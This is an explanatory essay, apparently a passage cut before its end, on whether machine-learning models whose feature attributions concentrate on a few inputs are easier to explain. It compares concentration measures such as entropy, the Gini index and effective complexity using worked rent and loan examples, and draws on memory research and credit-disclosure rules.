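# Is a Model Easier to Explain When a Few Features Carry Most of the Attribution?

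## What is claimed when one model is called simpler to explain than another?

Feature attribution explains a machine-learning model's output by giving each input a number for its share in the result. Researchers developed it because the most accurate models, such as deep neural networks and large collections of decision trees, are hard even for experts to follow. Some researchers have since used these numbers to grade how simple a model or an explanation is. Several of their measures give a better grade when a few inputs account for most of the attribution.

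Suppose that two models take the same 1,000 inputs and predict equally well, but 90% of the attribution is held by five inputs in model A and by 300 in model B. The claim at issue is that A is simpler to explain than B. It is appealing because an account of A can name just five inputs, while an account of B would be much longer. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) gave an early version of this reasoning in *Why Should I Trust You?*, arguing that when hundreds or thousands of inputs contribute significantly to a prediction, it is unreasonable to expect any user to comprehend why the model made it, even if the user can inspect every weight.

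Pairs of models like A and B do occur in practice, though their differences are usually less extreme. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) uses 93,510 comparisons to show that models with equivalent predictions can have quite different attributions, especially when the models are of different types, such as a tree model and a linear one. On that evidence, choosing a model also means choosing an explanation. In *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics*, Munoz, da Costa and colleagues (2023) trained four models on a dataset of US crime figures and measured what fraction of the inputs made up 80% of the total importance. A random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) needed 8.9%, a linear model 15.8% and a neural network 48.5%. The neural network made clearly larger errors, but the forest and the linear model were almost equally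 accurate, so the gap between those two is the fairer comparison.

### How a prediction becomes a set of attributions

A model here is a trained function that turns a list of input values into an output such as a price or a probability. A feature is one of the input variables, such as a pixel, a word, a gene, or a column in a table. An attribution is a number representing how much one feature contributed to the output, and an explainer is a method that produces attributions.

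SHAP, the best-known explainer, uses the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Each member receives the average of what they add when they join the team, taken over every order in which the members could join. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the features as the team and the prediction as the earnings.

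With two features the sum is short enough to do by hand. Take a model that predicts the monthly rent of a flat:

rent = 200 + 10 × (area in m²) − 20 × (distance from the centre in km)

The model is additive, which means that the effect of area is the same at every distance. Let the average flat in the data have 60 m² and lie 5 km out, so that the average prediction is 700. For a flat of 80 m² at 2 km the model predicts 960, and the Shapley values divide the difference of 260 between the two features. To see what each one adds, give any feature that has not yet "joined" its average value:

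- neither feature known: 700
- area known, distance average: 900
- distance known, area average: 760
- both known: 960

Area adds 900 − 700 = 200 if it joins first and 960 − 760 = 200 if it joins last, so its Shapley value is 200. Distance adds 60 in either order. The two values sum to 260, as they must, and area holds 77% of the total. Lundberg and Lee show that for a linear model with independent features, each Shapley value is the feature's weight times its difference from its average, which gives 10 × (80 − 60) = 200 for area and −20 × (2 − 5) = 60 for distance. In a model with an interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another, the two orders would generally give different increments, and the Shapley value would be their average. The number of subsets to compare also doubles with every added feature, so with around 1,000 features the software usually has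 to approximate the values or exploit the structure of the model.

Other explainers compute attributions differently. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, sort them by their built-in choices and argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions. For SHAP, the most important choice is what it means for a feature to be absent. LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many altered copies of the input by switching parts of it off, gives more weight to copies close to the original, and fits a small linear model to the outputs. The coefficients are the attributions. In their text experiments, the researchers also capped the number of words with non-zero coefficients at a chosen K, so a LIME explanation with K = 10 has at most ten words regardless of the model. Integrated gradients, the method of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), moves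 in a straight line from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the actual input and adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along the way. On the rent model, with the average flat as baseline, it again gives 200 and 60. For the same model and flat, a baseline of zero area and zero distance gives 800 and −40, which raises area's share of the total absolute attribution from 77% to 95%.

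### One prediction or the whole dataset

The scores so far are local, meaning that they concern a single prediction. Global attribution concerns the model's behaviour across a whole dataset. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) draws this distinction in the same terms. The usual way to get global scores from local ones is to average the absolute values of each feature's local scores, then rank the features by these averages. The calculation below uses three flats whose averages are the 60 m² and 5 km used above.

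| Flat | Predicted rent | Area | Distance | Area's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m², 2 km | 960 | +200 | +60 | 77% |
| 60 m², 9 km | 620 | 0 | −80 | 0% |
| 40 m², 4 km | 520 | −200 | +20 | 91% |
| Mean absolute score | | 133 | 53 | 71% |

The signs have to be dropped because otherwise the +200 and the −200 would cancel, and area would seem not to matter. But the global figure of 71% doesn't fit any of the three flats very well, and it fits the second badly because all of that flat's attribution is on distance.

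For *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten developers who had experience with these tools, and all of them used such averaged rankings in their work. Some knew that a feature with a large influence in rare cases ends up low in the ranking. The paper adds that an average can hide how a model treats a particular group, such as older patients.

If the 90% is a global figure, model A's five features may not be the ones that matter most in a minority of cases. Model B's 300 features may be spread across the dataset, with each prediction relying on only a few of them, and a different few each time. B would then be easy to explain case by case, though hard to summarise as a whole.

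### What is supposed to be simple

"Simple" can describe the function the model computes, the explanation someone shows, or the work a reader has to do. People easily confuse these because all three are simple in small examples like the rent formula.

In the crime data, the model with the shortest list of important features also had the most jagged function. Besides concentration, Munoz and colleagues measured how often the average prediction changes direction as one feature rises, on a scale where 0 means never. The random forest had the most concentrated importance of the four models and also the highest score for changes of direction, 0.247. The linear model scored 0, and the neural network, whose importance was spread over nearly half the features, scored 0.040. Their other case study, on census data, has the same pattern, with the boosted-tree model XGBoost highest on both measures.

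A simpler explanation can also mean one that takes the reader less effort to understand. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) define an explanation's complexity as the cognitive effort it requires of the user, but acknowledge that the formulas in the literature measure some notion of the explanation's size. They describe one popular formula, the entropy of the attribution shares, as computationally convenient, and leave open whether it matches how people think of complexity. The formula is computed only from a list of numbers, so whether it tracks a person's effort has to be tested empirically.

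A short explanation also has to be true and useful. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model responds to. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) measures it by resetting groups of features to a baseline and checking how closely the change in output follows the sum of their attributions. In the rent example, resetting the area of the first flat to 60 m² lowers the prediction by 200, which is exactly the attribution for area. An explainer that attributed the entire 260 to area would produce a more concentrated but false explanation.

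Simulatability is the degree to which a person can work out the model's output for a given input. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes a strict version, in which the person takes the input and the model's parameters and steps through every calculation in reasonable time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses the word in much the same sense. A reader can easily do this with the rent formula, but cannot price the next flat from the attributions 200 and 60 alone. Subhash and colleagues make the more general point that a list of attributions does not in itself provide a way to predict an output. An explanation can therefore be short and perfectly faithful without enabling its reader to predict what the model will do.

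### Ranking explainers and ranking models

Much of the literature on concentration compares explanations of the same model rather than different models. Bhatt and colleagues wrote for a practitioner who has one trained model and must choose among many explainers. They proposed low complexity as a criterion, alongside high faithfulness and low sensitivity to small changes in the input. On their measure, the simplest explanation puts all the attribution on one feature. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, also treats explanations that rest on fewer features as generally preferable. *Spectral Model eXplainer* (2026) compares four explainers on the same models of spectral data and finds that its own method and SHAP concentrate importance in fewer elements than the other two, but warns that simplicity alone does not guarantee a good explanation. Because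 the model is held fixed in these comparisons, any difference in concentration must come from the explainers.

Munoz and colleagues state that they aim to compare models rather than evaluate explainers, and they hold that concentrated importance "simplifies model interpretation by highlighting the most influential features". Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018) had already used concentration to compare models in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*. They applied the same explainer to models trained with and without adversarial training, which makes a small change to each training example, chosen to make the model's error as large as possible. With integrated gradients as the explainer, adversarial training raised the Gini index of the attributions (a measure of inequality that runs from 0 towards 1) by 0.06 on images of handwritten digits and lowered accuracy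 by 0.8%. On a table of spam data, it raised the index by 0.17 and lowered accuracy by 0.9%. On pictures of clothing, it raised the index by 0.06 but lowered accuracy by 4.7%, too large a loss to call the two models "equally accurate". The researchers regard adversarial training as a tool for producing more explainable models.

The claim that A is simpler than B ranks two models, and the usual argument for the metrics does not fully support such a ranking. Bhatt and colleagues reason that an explanation should use few features because people cannot process much information at once. That is a good reason to prefer the shorter of two equally faithful accounts of one model. It is a reason to call A simpler than B only if the short account of A leaves out little that a reader needs to know about A. The list of five features omits how the five combine, which may be most of what there is to understand.

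Holding the explainer fixed is also harder than it sounds. *Benchmarking Classical Machine Learning Models for Shading-Fault Detection in Rooftop Photovoltaic Systems* (2026) applies SHAP to seven classifiers, but the scores are in log-odds for two of them and in probabilities for the rest. Raw scores on these two scales are not comparable, so the study converts them to shares of each model's total. This removes the units, but the results are still shares of log-odds for two models and of probabilities for the other five. *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction* (2026) covers twelve families of model that predict whether a tumour peptide will provoke an immune response. In the five families that fit a separate coefficient for every gene name, between 68.7% and 81.7% of the attribution is assigned to gene name, one of seven features. Nearest-neighbour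 models spread the attribution more evenly than any other family. The high concentration may have more to do with how the five families encode a category than with how easy they are to understand.

### Three readings of the claim

Authors who connect few features with interpretability have meant different things by interpretability. Most count the features a model uses, whereas concentration measures how unevenly attribution is spread across them. Model A may well use all 1,000 features, with 995 of them sharing the last 10% of the attribution, and it would then have the same feature count as B. These authors' arguments for small models apply to A only to the extent that a reader can safely ignore those 995 features.

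On the identity reading, concentration is the same thing as interpretability. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021), a survey, reports that the literature often equates a model's complexity with its lack of interpretability, and describes a scoring method that rates a model as more explainable when it uses fewer features. Taken as a definition, this reading makes A more interpretable regardless of what anyone can do with A. But a single concentrated model that nobody can follow would show that this isn't what people mean by the word.

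Concentration can be read as one of several components of interpretability. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) scores a model on how many features it uses, how many pairs of features interact, and how many features have an effect that changes direction. A model that does better on one component may do worse on others, so the more concentrated model can be called simpler to explain only if the other components are equal, which is seldom true of real models.

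On the proxy reading, concentration is a sign of interpretability rather than part of it, and is useful because it is easy to compute. *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022) calls the number of features an "often suitable proxy" for complexity and therefore for interpretability, though it acknowledges that both terms are highly subjective. A proxy can rank most pairs of models correctly and still be wrong about A and B. How far to trust it depends on how well it predicts what people can do with a model, which only experiments with people can measure.

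## How is the concentration of attribution measured?

Researchers measure concentration in at least six ways, and two models can change places when the measure changes. Most of the measures begin with the same step: drop the sign of each attribution and divide by the total, so that every feature has a share of the whole. With d features and attributions a₁ to a_d, the share of feature i is

pᵢ = |aᵢ| ÷ (|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |a_d|)

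For the flat of 80 m² at 2 km, attributions of 200 for area and 60 for distance give shares of 0.77 and 0.23. A feature that lowers the rent counts as much as one that raises it by the same amount. A global score uses the mean absolute attributions instead of the attributions for one prediction.

### Measures that need only the shares

Bhatt and colleagues define the complexity of an explanation as the Shannon entropy of its shares:

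entropy complexity = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_d ln p_d)

A feature with no attribution adds nothing to the sum. The result is 0 when one feature has all the attribution and ln d when all d features have equal shares. Bhatt and colleagues argue that an explanation with equal shares would be complex even if it were faithful, and might be too hard for a user to understand, especially when d is large. They also draw on philosophers of science who favour minimal explanations, which contain only the relevant and representative features.

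Entropy is hard to interpret directly, but e raised to the entropy gives an effective number of features, which equals k when k features share the attribution equally. For the flat, the entropy is 0.54 and the effective number is 1.7. In the opening example, suppose model A's five main features share their 90% equally and the other 995 share the remaining 10% equally. The minor features then raise the effective number from 5 to about 12. On the same assumption, model B has an effective number of about 450.

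The Gini index, which economists use for incomes, works with the differences between shares. Take every pair of features in both orders, add up the absolute differences, and divide by 2d:

G = (1 ÷ 2d) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |pᵢ − pⱼ|

A higher Gini index means more concentration. When k of the d features split the attribution equally, the index is 1 − k/d, so it ranges from 0 when all features have equal shares to 1 − 1/d when one feature has everything. Model A scores about 0.90 and model B 0.60. Chalasani and colleagues wanted attributions in which irrelevant and weakly relevant features have negligible scores, because customers, data scientists and regulators who ask about a loan decision want the reason in simple terms. They chose the Gini index because it meets a set of formal criteria for measures of sparsity (having few values that matter), and because others had already applied it to neural network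 weights.

The most literal measure of concentration is a count of features. *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2020) uses the number of features with non-zero attribution as a measure of complexity. Many explainers rarely give an exact zero, so a common variant counts the features whose share of the total exceeds a small threshold. The result can depend heavily on that threshold. At 1%, model A has five features above the threshold and model B has none, because each of B's 300 main features has a share of only 0.3%. A careless reader would conclude that B is the simpler model. At 0.1%, the counts are 5 for A and 300 for B.

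Munoz and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing how much of the attribution the list must cover. Sort the shares from largest to smallest, and find the smallest k for which

p₍₁₎ + p₍₂₎ + … + p₍ₖ₎ ≥ α

The opening example uses this measure with α = 0.9, which gives 5 for A and 300 for B. Munoz and colleagues divide k by the number of features, which gives 0.5% and 30%. They reason that when this percentage is low, a few features account for most of what the model does.

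Their other measure of concentration is the distance between the actual shares P and a uniform spread U, in which every feature has a share of 1/d. A model with uniform importance is their benchmark for complexity, since anyone who wanted to understand it would have to consider all the features equally. The distance is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares both P and U with their average M:

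divergence = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(U‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ ÷ mᵢ)

Munoz and colleagues preferred the Jensen-Shannon measure to the simpler KL(P‖U) because it is symmetric and stays between 0 and 1. In natural logarithms, KL(P‖U) equals ln d minus the entropy complexity, so for a fixed number of features it would always produce the same ranking as entropy, whereas the Jensen-Shannon measure can produce a different one.

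### A measure that also runs the model

Anyone who has the list of attributions can compute all of these scores without having the model. Effective complexity, which Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez also proposed, requires the model itself. Sort the features by absolute attribution, hold the top k at their actual values, and let the rest vary as they do in the data. Then average the loss, which is some chosen measure of how far the model's outputs move from the original prediction. Effective complexity is the smallest k that keeps this average below a tolerance ε:

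k* = smallest k such that E[loss(original prediction, prediction with only the top k features fixed)] < ε

In the rent model, the flat of 80 m² at 2 km has a predicted rent of 960. Area comes first because it has the larger attribution. With area held at 80 m² and distance set to 2, 9 and 4 km, the values for the three flats in the earlier table, the predictions are 960, 820 and 920. If the loss is the absolute difference in rent from the original prediction, it averages 60. The effective complexity is therefore 1 with a tolerance of 100, because area alone is enough, and 2 with a tolerance of 50, because both features are needed.

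Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez wanted a score that accounts for interactions between features, which a count of individual features cannot do. They vary all the unimportant features together, so the loss includes any joint effect those features have. A low score means that a reader can ignore some features that affect the output only slightly. The explanation loses some accuracy but applies more broadly, since it still roughly holds when the ignored features change.

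This calculation uses only the order of the attributions. If an explainer wrongly gives the entire 260 to distance, its entropy complexity is 0, the best possible score. But with distance fixed at 2 km and area free to vary, the predictions are 960, 760 and 560, which differ from the original by 200 on average. At a tolerance of 100, the effective complexity rises from 1 to 2. Effective complexity therefore penalizes a wrong ranking, which the other measures do not detect. It does not detect every wrong attribution, though. An explainer that wrongly gave the entire 260 to area would still rank the features correctly, so it would have the same effective complexity as the correct explanation.

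Effective complexity is also slower to compute than the entropy, the Gini index and the threshold count, which can be calculated from the attributions without running the model again. In the classification tasks of *DocXEval*, measures that remove features in ranked order took about three seconds per prediction.

### Two lists of ten features

Models A and B are so far apart that most of the measures agree about them. Closer cases are less tidy. Consider two explanations, each with ten features:

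- X has two features with a share of 0.5 each and eight with nothing.
- Y has one feature with a share of 0.892 and nine with 0.012 each.

| Measure | X | Y | Simpler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy complexity | 0.69 | 0.58 | Y |
| Effective number of features | 2.0 | 1.8 | Y |
| Gini index | 0.80 | 0.79 | X |
| Divergence from uniform | 0.61 | 0.52 | X |
| Features with a share above 1% | 2 | 10 | X |
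| Features with a share above 5% | 2 | 1 | Y |
| Features needed for 80% | 2 | 1 | Y |
| Features needed for 90% | 2 | 2 | tie |
| Features needed for 95% | 2 | 6 | X |

Effective complexity is missing from the table because the shares alone do not determine it.

The measures disagree about X and Y because the running totals cross. The top feature covers 89.2% of the attribution in Y and only 50% in X, but the top two cover 90.4% in Y and all of it in X. The entropy, the Gini index and the divergence from uniform can disagree only when the totals cross in this way. If one list's running total is sometimes higher and never lower, that list is more concentrated on all three measures. This result comes from the theory of inequality, and it holds because each measure shows less concentration whenever some attribution moves from a larger share to a smaller one. With the even split assumed above,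 A's running total is higher than B's at every length short of the full 1,000, so A is more concentrated on all three.

Whether X or Y is simpler for a reader depends on how much of the attribution the reader can leave out. Describing Y takes one feature if 89% of the attribution is enough, but six if the reader wants 95%. Subhash and colleagues point out that a patient or a loan applicant may have no time for a complex description, while a scientist who uses a model to study how proteins interact may accept a longer list, and would rather weed out false leads than miss a real one. Y might be better for the patient and X for the scientist. The nine small shares might also be only noise from the explainer's approximations, in which case Y is really an explanation with one feature. None of the formulas can determine whether this is so, because noise and small real effects look the same in a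 list of shares.

### When there are thousands of features

Some of the measures give the number of features a reader would have to consider, and others give that number relative to the total available. The difference is easy to overlook with ten features but can be extreme with 10,000. If 100 of 10,000 features share the attribution equally, the Gini index is 1 − 100/10,000 = 0.99, close to the maximum, even though a full account would have to name 100 features. The table compares this case with one in which 5 of 20 features share the attribution equally.

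| Measure | 5 of 20 features | 100 of 10,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of features | 5 | 100 |
| Number needed for 90% | 5 | 90 |
| Gini index | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Proportion needed for 90% | 25% | 0.9% |
| Entropy divided by ln d | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Divergence from uniform | 0.55 | 0.96 |

The explanation with five features is far simpler by the effective number and by the number of features needed for 90% of the attribution, but the explanation with 100 features is simpler by the other four measures.

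The stated reason for keeping explanations short favours the absolute numbers. If explanations should be short because people cannot process much at once, the limit is on the number of items, and it doesn't grow when someone adds columns to the dataset. A reader who can manage about seven features can manage seven out of 20 or seven out of 10,000. That reader can't tell from a score of 0.99 whether the list is short enough to take in.

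When two models have the same number of inputs, as A and B do with 1,000 each, dividing by d or by ln d doesn't change their order. The division can mislead when people compare scores across datasets or treat a particular value as good enough. It also makes large differences look small. With 10,000 features, an equal split among 10 of them gives a Gini index of 0.999 and an equal split among 100 gives 0.990, so a list ten times as long lowers the index by only 0.009. Similarly, on handwritten digits with 784 pixels, the rise of 0.06 that Chalasani and colleagues obtained from adversarial training would correspond to about 47 fewer pixels if those that mattered all had equal shares.

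### Criteria from signals and incomes

Hurley and Rickard's *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008) sets out six properties that a measure of sparsity should have, and these are the formal criteria behind the choice of the Gini index. Four come from principles of income inequality that the economist Hugh Dalton proposed in 1920. They apply to sparsity because a sparse set of coefficients is like a very unequal society, in which a few people have nearly all the wealth. In the table below, entropy complexity meets a criterion if it falls when sparsity should rise, rises when sparsity should fall, and stays the same when sparsity should. The answers for entropy follow directly from its formula.

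| Criterion | Change to the list | Sparsity should | Gini index | Entropy complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Move some value from a large item to a smaller one | fall | meets it | meets it |
| Scaling | Multiply every item by the same number | stay the same | meets it | meets it |
| Rising Tide | Add the same amount to every item | fall | meets it | meets it |
| Cloning | Duplicate the whole list | stay the same | meets it | fails |
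| Bill Gates | Let one item grow enormously | rise | meets it | meets it |
| Babies | Add items with the value zero | rise | meets it | fails |

*Sparsity Measure of a Network Graph* (2016) reports that the Gini index was the only one of the fifteen measures in Hurley and Rickard's comparison that met all six criteria. *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (2025) lists the PQ Index, which compares two kinds of average of the same values, as also meeting all six.

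Meeting the criteria counts in a measure's favor only if they suit its purpose, and two of them are doubtful for explanations. Cloning makes sense for incomes, since a country should not count as more or less equal merely because it has twice as many people, but the reader of an explanation has to get through the whole list of features. If every feature in X is duplicated, four features each have a quarter of the attribution. The Gini index is still 0.80, while the effective number of features doubles from 2 to 4. If simplicity is about the reader's effort, a measure of it should change when the list doubles.

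The Babies property has the opposite fault. If the model behind X is given another 90 inputs that it never uses, the Gini index rises from 0.80 to 0.98, although the explanation still consists of the same two features and its entropy is still 0.69. Chalasani and colleagues met this problem in practice. Most of a digit image is black, and their mushroom data turns 22 categorical features into 120 columns that are mostly zeros. Even an ordinarily trained model can have a high Gini index on such data, so they reported the difference in the index between models instead of its value for each model.

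The Babies criterion, which says that adding zeros should increase measured sparsity, has some merit. A reader who learns that 98 of 100 inputs don't matter has learned more than one who learns that eight of ten don't, and in signal compression the goal is to have fewer values to store. But a measure that satisfies Babies reflects how many inputs the reader can ignore, which is different from how many are left to understand, and that number is two in both cases.

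Entropy complexity fails only Cloning and Babies, and it does so because it tracks the number of items. On this argument, those failures count in its favour. The other four criteria are easier to accept for explanations, though Scaling, which allows comparison between models whose outputs are in different units, also removes the size of the effect from the score. A flat of 61 m² at 4.85 km has attributions of 10 and 3, the same shares as the flat with 200 and 60, so both get the same score on every measure that uses shares. Yet the first flat's predicted rent is only 13 above the average, so there is hardly anything to explain.

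### Which measures researchers use now

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) is the widest survey of such measures. It collects 362 publications that propose ways to evaluate explanations without human participants, and sorts the proposals into 41 groups. One group, for the size of an explanation, has 51 references, the third most of any. For attributions, it contains the number of non-zero features, counts above a threshold, curves that combine the counts at many thresholds, the entropy, the Gini index, and the size of the computer file that stores the explanation, on the assumption that sparse explanations compress better. The review cites three papers for the entropy and one, by Chalasani and colleagues, for the Gini index. These counts are weak evidence of how widely each measure is used, because the review looked for original proposals and left out papers that only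 applied an existing measure. The compactness of the highlighted region in an image belongs to a separate group.

Dembinsky and colleagues treat short explanations as a proxy for interpretability. They found that few of the measures they reviewed have a threshold or benchmark for a good score. For example, an entropy complexity of 2.5 has no agreed meaning, so the scores are mainly useful for comparisons.

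The 2026 document benchmark *DocXEval* uses four of the measures: a count above a threshold, the entropy, the Gini index and effective complexity, which is also a count. Because documents differ in length, the benchmark makes the scores comparable by dividing the entropy by the logarithm of the number of features and both counts by the number of features. The Gini index is already relative. All four scores can therefore rate 100 features out of 10,000 as more concentrated than 5 out of 20, and none gives the number of words or image patches that a reader would have to consider.

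Dembinsky and colleagues left for future work the question of when measures agree and when they contradict each other. *DocXEval* provides some evidence by comparing how the measures rank explanations across 13 explainers, four models and eight datasets. It uses a correlation in which 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The threshold count, the entropy and the Gini index correlate at about 0.54 to 0.66. This agreement is only moderate, even though all three are calculated from the same list of shares, which suggests that the conflict between X and Y also arises in practice.

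Effective complexity has almost no correlation with the other three measures. *DocXEval* calls this expected, because effective complexity depends on how the model responds to altered inputs. It is still a problem for treating the four as measures of one property, since an explanation can score well on concentration even when the model's output depends on many more features than the top few. The correlations come from rankings of explainers, so they do not show how often the measures would rank two models differently under the same explainer. When comparing two models, the safest evidence that attribution is more concentrated in one is a running total that is higher at every length, because entropy and the Gini index then give the same ranking.

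## Why might fewer important features make a model easier to understand?

Concentrated attribution is an advantage only if short lists of features help people. In *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) begin their case for short explanations with the claim that human memory can handle only about seven "cognitive entities" at once, a figure from George Miller's 1956 paper *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*.

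### What the memory experiments measured

In some of the experiments George Miller reviewed, people heard a single tone and had to identify which one it was from a known set. They began to confuse the tones once the set had more than five or six. In other experiments, people heard a list and repeated it in order. They managed about nine binary digits, but only about five one-syllable words. Miller suspected that the limits in the two kinds of experiment were similar only by coincidence. He measured the memory limit in "chunks", groups of items that a person treats as one. One volunteer learned to convert groups of binary digits into single larger numbers, and could then repeat 40 binary digits without error.

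Nelson Cowan's 2001 review, *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory*, focused on experiments in which people had little chance to group or rehearse the items. Adults in these experiments held three to five chunks in memory, so four is a better estimate than seven for unfamiliar material.

Neither number probably applies directly to a list of features. In the memory tests, the items were usually gone by the time people answered, whereas a reader can look back at a printed list. If the features simply add up, as in the rent formula, a reader with a pencil can get through 40 of them while remembering only a running total. If the effect of one feature depends on three others, the reader has to think about all four together, which is roughly Cowan's limit. So the memory experiments give a better reason to avoid complicated interactions than to avoid long lists. *Explainable AI* (2017), a paper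 on what AI researchers could learn from the social sciences, acknowledges that a visual display might show many causes at once, and that some models may be simple enough to explain without selecting causes.

The argument is more convincing with hundreds or thousands of features, because time and attention are limits even when memory isn't. At two seconds each, model B's 300 main features would take ten minutes just to read. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021) imagine a doctor who has to weigh thousands of symptoms at once, and argue that a separate score for every feature will rarely be informative at that scale. They propose grouping related features and scoring each group. This resembles Miller's chunking, and it shortens the explanation without changing the model.

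### People explain with a few causes

People leave out most causes when they explain an event, even when their memory isn't under strain. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Tim Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications, mostly from philosophy and psychology, on how people explain things to each other. A main finding is that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event and instead pick one or two causes as the explanation. In one example, a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car accident contains over 20 events and 30 causes relevant to the accident, but people who explain it mention only a few. Based on this finding, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues propose as a design principle that machine explanations should include only the most relevant facts.

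But people select causes partly by how abnormal they were, not just by the size of their effect. Tim Miller discusses the explosion of the Challenger space shuttle, which needed both faulty seals and oxygen. "Faulty seals" is a good explanation, while "there was oxygen in the atmosphere" is a bad one because oxygen is present at every launch.

Attribution can handle this example, because an explainer that measures each feature from its average gives no attribution to a feature with its usual value. This is why the flat with an average area of 60 m² had an attribution of 0 for area. But people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and attribution is less suited to that. The flat of 80 m² at 2 km rents for 960, while one of the same size at 9 km rents for 820. Area has the larger attribution for the first flat, but distance accounts for the entire difference in rent.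 A short list of top features can therefore fail to explain the difference the reader is asking about.

Evidence also suggests that people prefer explanations with fewer causes. In a study that Tim Miller reviews, Read and Marcus-Newhall told people about a woman with weight gain, fatigue and nausea. People preferred the explanation that she was pregnant to one in which she had stopped exercising and had mononucleosis and a stomach virus. This is weaker support for concentration than it appears, because pregnancy is a single cause of three symptoms, while a feature list gives several causes of one output. When Lombrozo later told people how common the diseases were, the preference was weaker, but many still chose the single cause when the separate causes were jointly more likely. Preferring short explanations can therefore lead people to the wrong one. Kulesza and colleagues also found that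 users of a song recommender built better mental models from more complete explanations.

### Leaving out what makes no difference

Scientists also leave out most of what they know when they explain something, and some philosophers, including those Bhatt and colleagues draw on, consider this a virtue. Batterman and Rice's *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014) is a well-known defence of highly simplified models. One of its examples models a fluid as identical particles that hop around a grid and collide according to a few rules. No real fluid is like this, yet the model reproduces the large-scale flow of real fluids.

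Batterman and Rice argue that the model explains the flow because physicists can show that the molecular details make no difference to the large-scale behaviour, so that very different fluids, and the model itself, all flow in the same way. They consider this demonstration a central part of the explanation, and deny that sharing a few important features with real fluids is enough.

By this standard, someone who explains model A by its five main features also needs a reason to ignore the other 995. Their small attributions are some evidence that they can be ignored, but together they carry 10% of the attribution, which might be enough to reverse a close decision. Effective complexity comes closer to what Batterman and Rice ask for because it measures how much the output changes when the remaining features vary. But it covers only one prediction, whereas the physicists' argument covers a whole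 class of systems.

### The reasons for refusing a loan

US lenders have long had to write short explanations of this kind. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses an application to disclose the principal reasons. In its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets no required number of reasons but advises that more than four are "not likely to be helpful" to the applicant.

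This is not a limit of four, though people sometimes treat it as one. The commentary also requires a lender that uses a scoring system to disclose every factor that was a principal reason, so if a refusal had six principal reasons, the lender would have to disclose all six. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, comes closer to a fixed limit. When a lender used a credit score, it must disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is among them. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, but none of the three principal changes listed in Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) concerns the number of reasons.

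The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons from a scoring system. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for those who only just passed. Suppose a lender adds up points for six factors, approves anyone with at least 100, and refuses an applicant with 66.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of all applicants | Shortfall | Share of shortfall |
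|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 10 | 35 | 25 | 46% |
| Debt relative to income | 12 | 27 | 15 | 28% |
| Length of credit history | 12 | 20 | 8 | 15% |
| Recent applications | 9 | 13 | 4 | 7% |
| Years at address | 8 | 10 | 2 | 4% |
| Employment | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 66 | 120 | 54 | 100% |

For an additive score with independent features, these shortfalls are the Shapley values with the sign reversed, so the first of the CFPB's methods ranks the factors in the same order as SHAP. The top four factors account for 96% of the total shortfall, so a letter that names them leaves out very little. If the shortfall were spread evenly over 300 factors, no four would represent it, and the lender might struggle to identify the principal reasons. This is probably the best practical argument for concentration, because the lender has to write the letter whatever the model is like.

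The letter serves a limited purpose, though. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short, so the applicant can learn which factors counted without learning how the score works. Other purposes require more disclosure. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that a Colorado law taking effect in January 2027 will require banks to show customers all the data an AI system used to deny them a loan, and to give them a way to correct mistakes. Four main reasons would be little help in finding those mistakes, which could be anywhere in the data.

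### How many features would reverse the decision

Sun, Chen and colleagues propose a different way to count the features behind a decision. Their Sparse Explanation Value (SEV) applies to models that choose between two outcomes, such as approving or refusing a loan. It compares the case with a reference point, which is a typical case that gets the opposite outcome. One version, SEV−, starts from the actual case and counts the fewest features that have to move to their reference values before the decision changes:

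SEV− = smallest number of features in a set S such that the decision changes when every feature in S takes its reference value

The other version, SEV+, starts from the reference point and counts the fewest features that must change to the actual case's values for the reference to get the same decision as the case.

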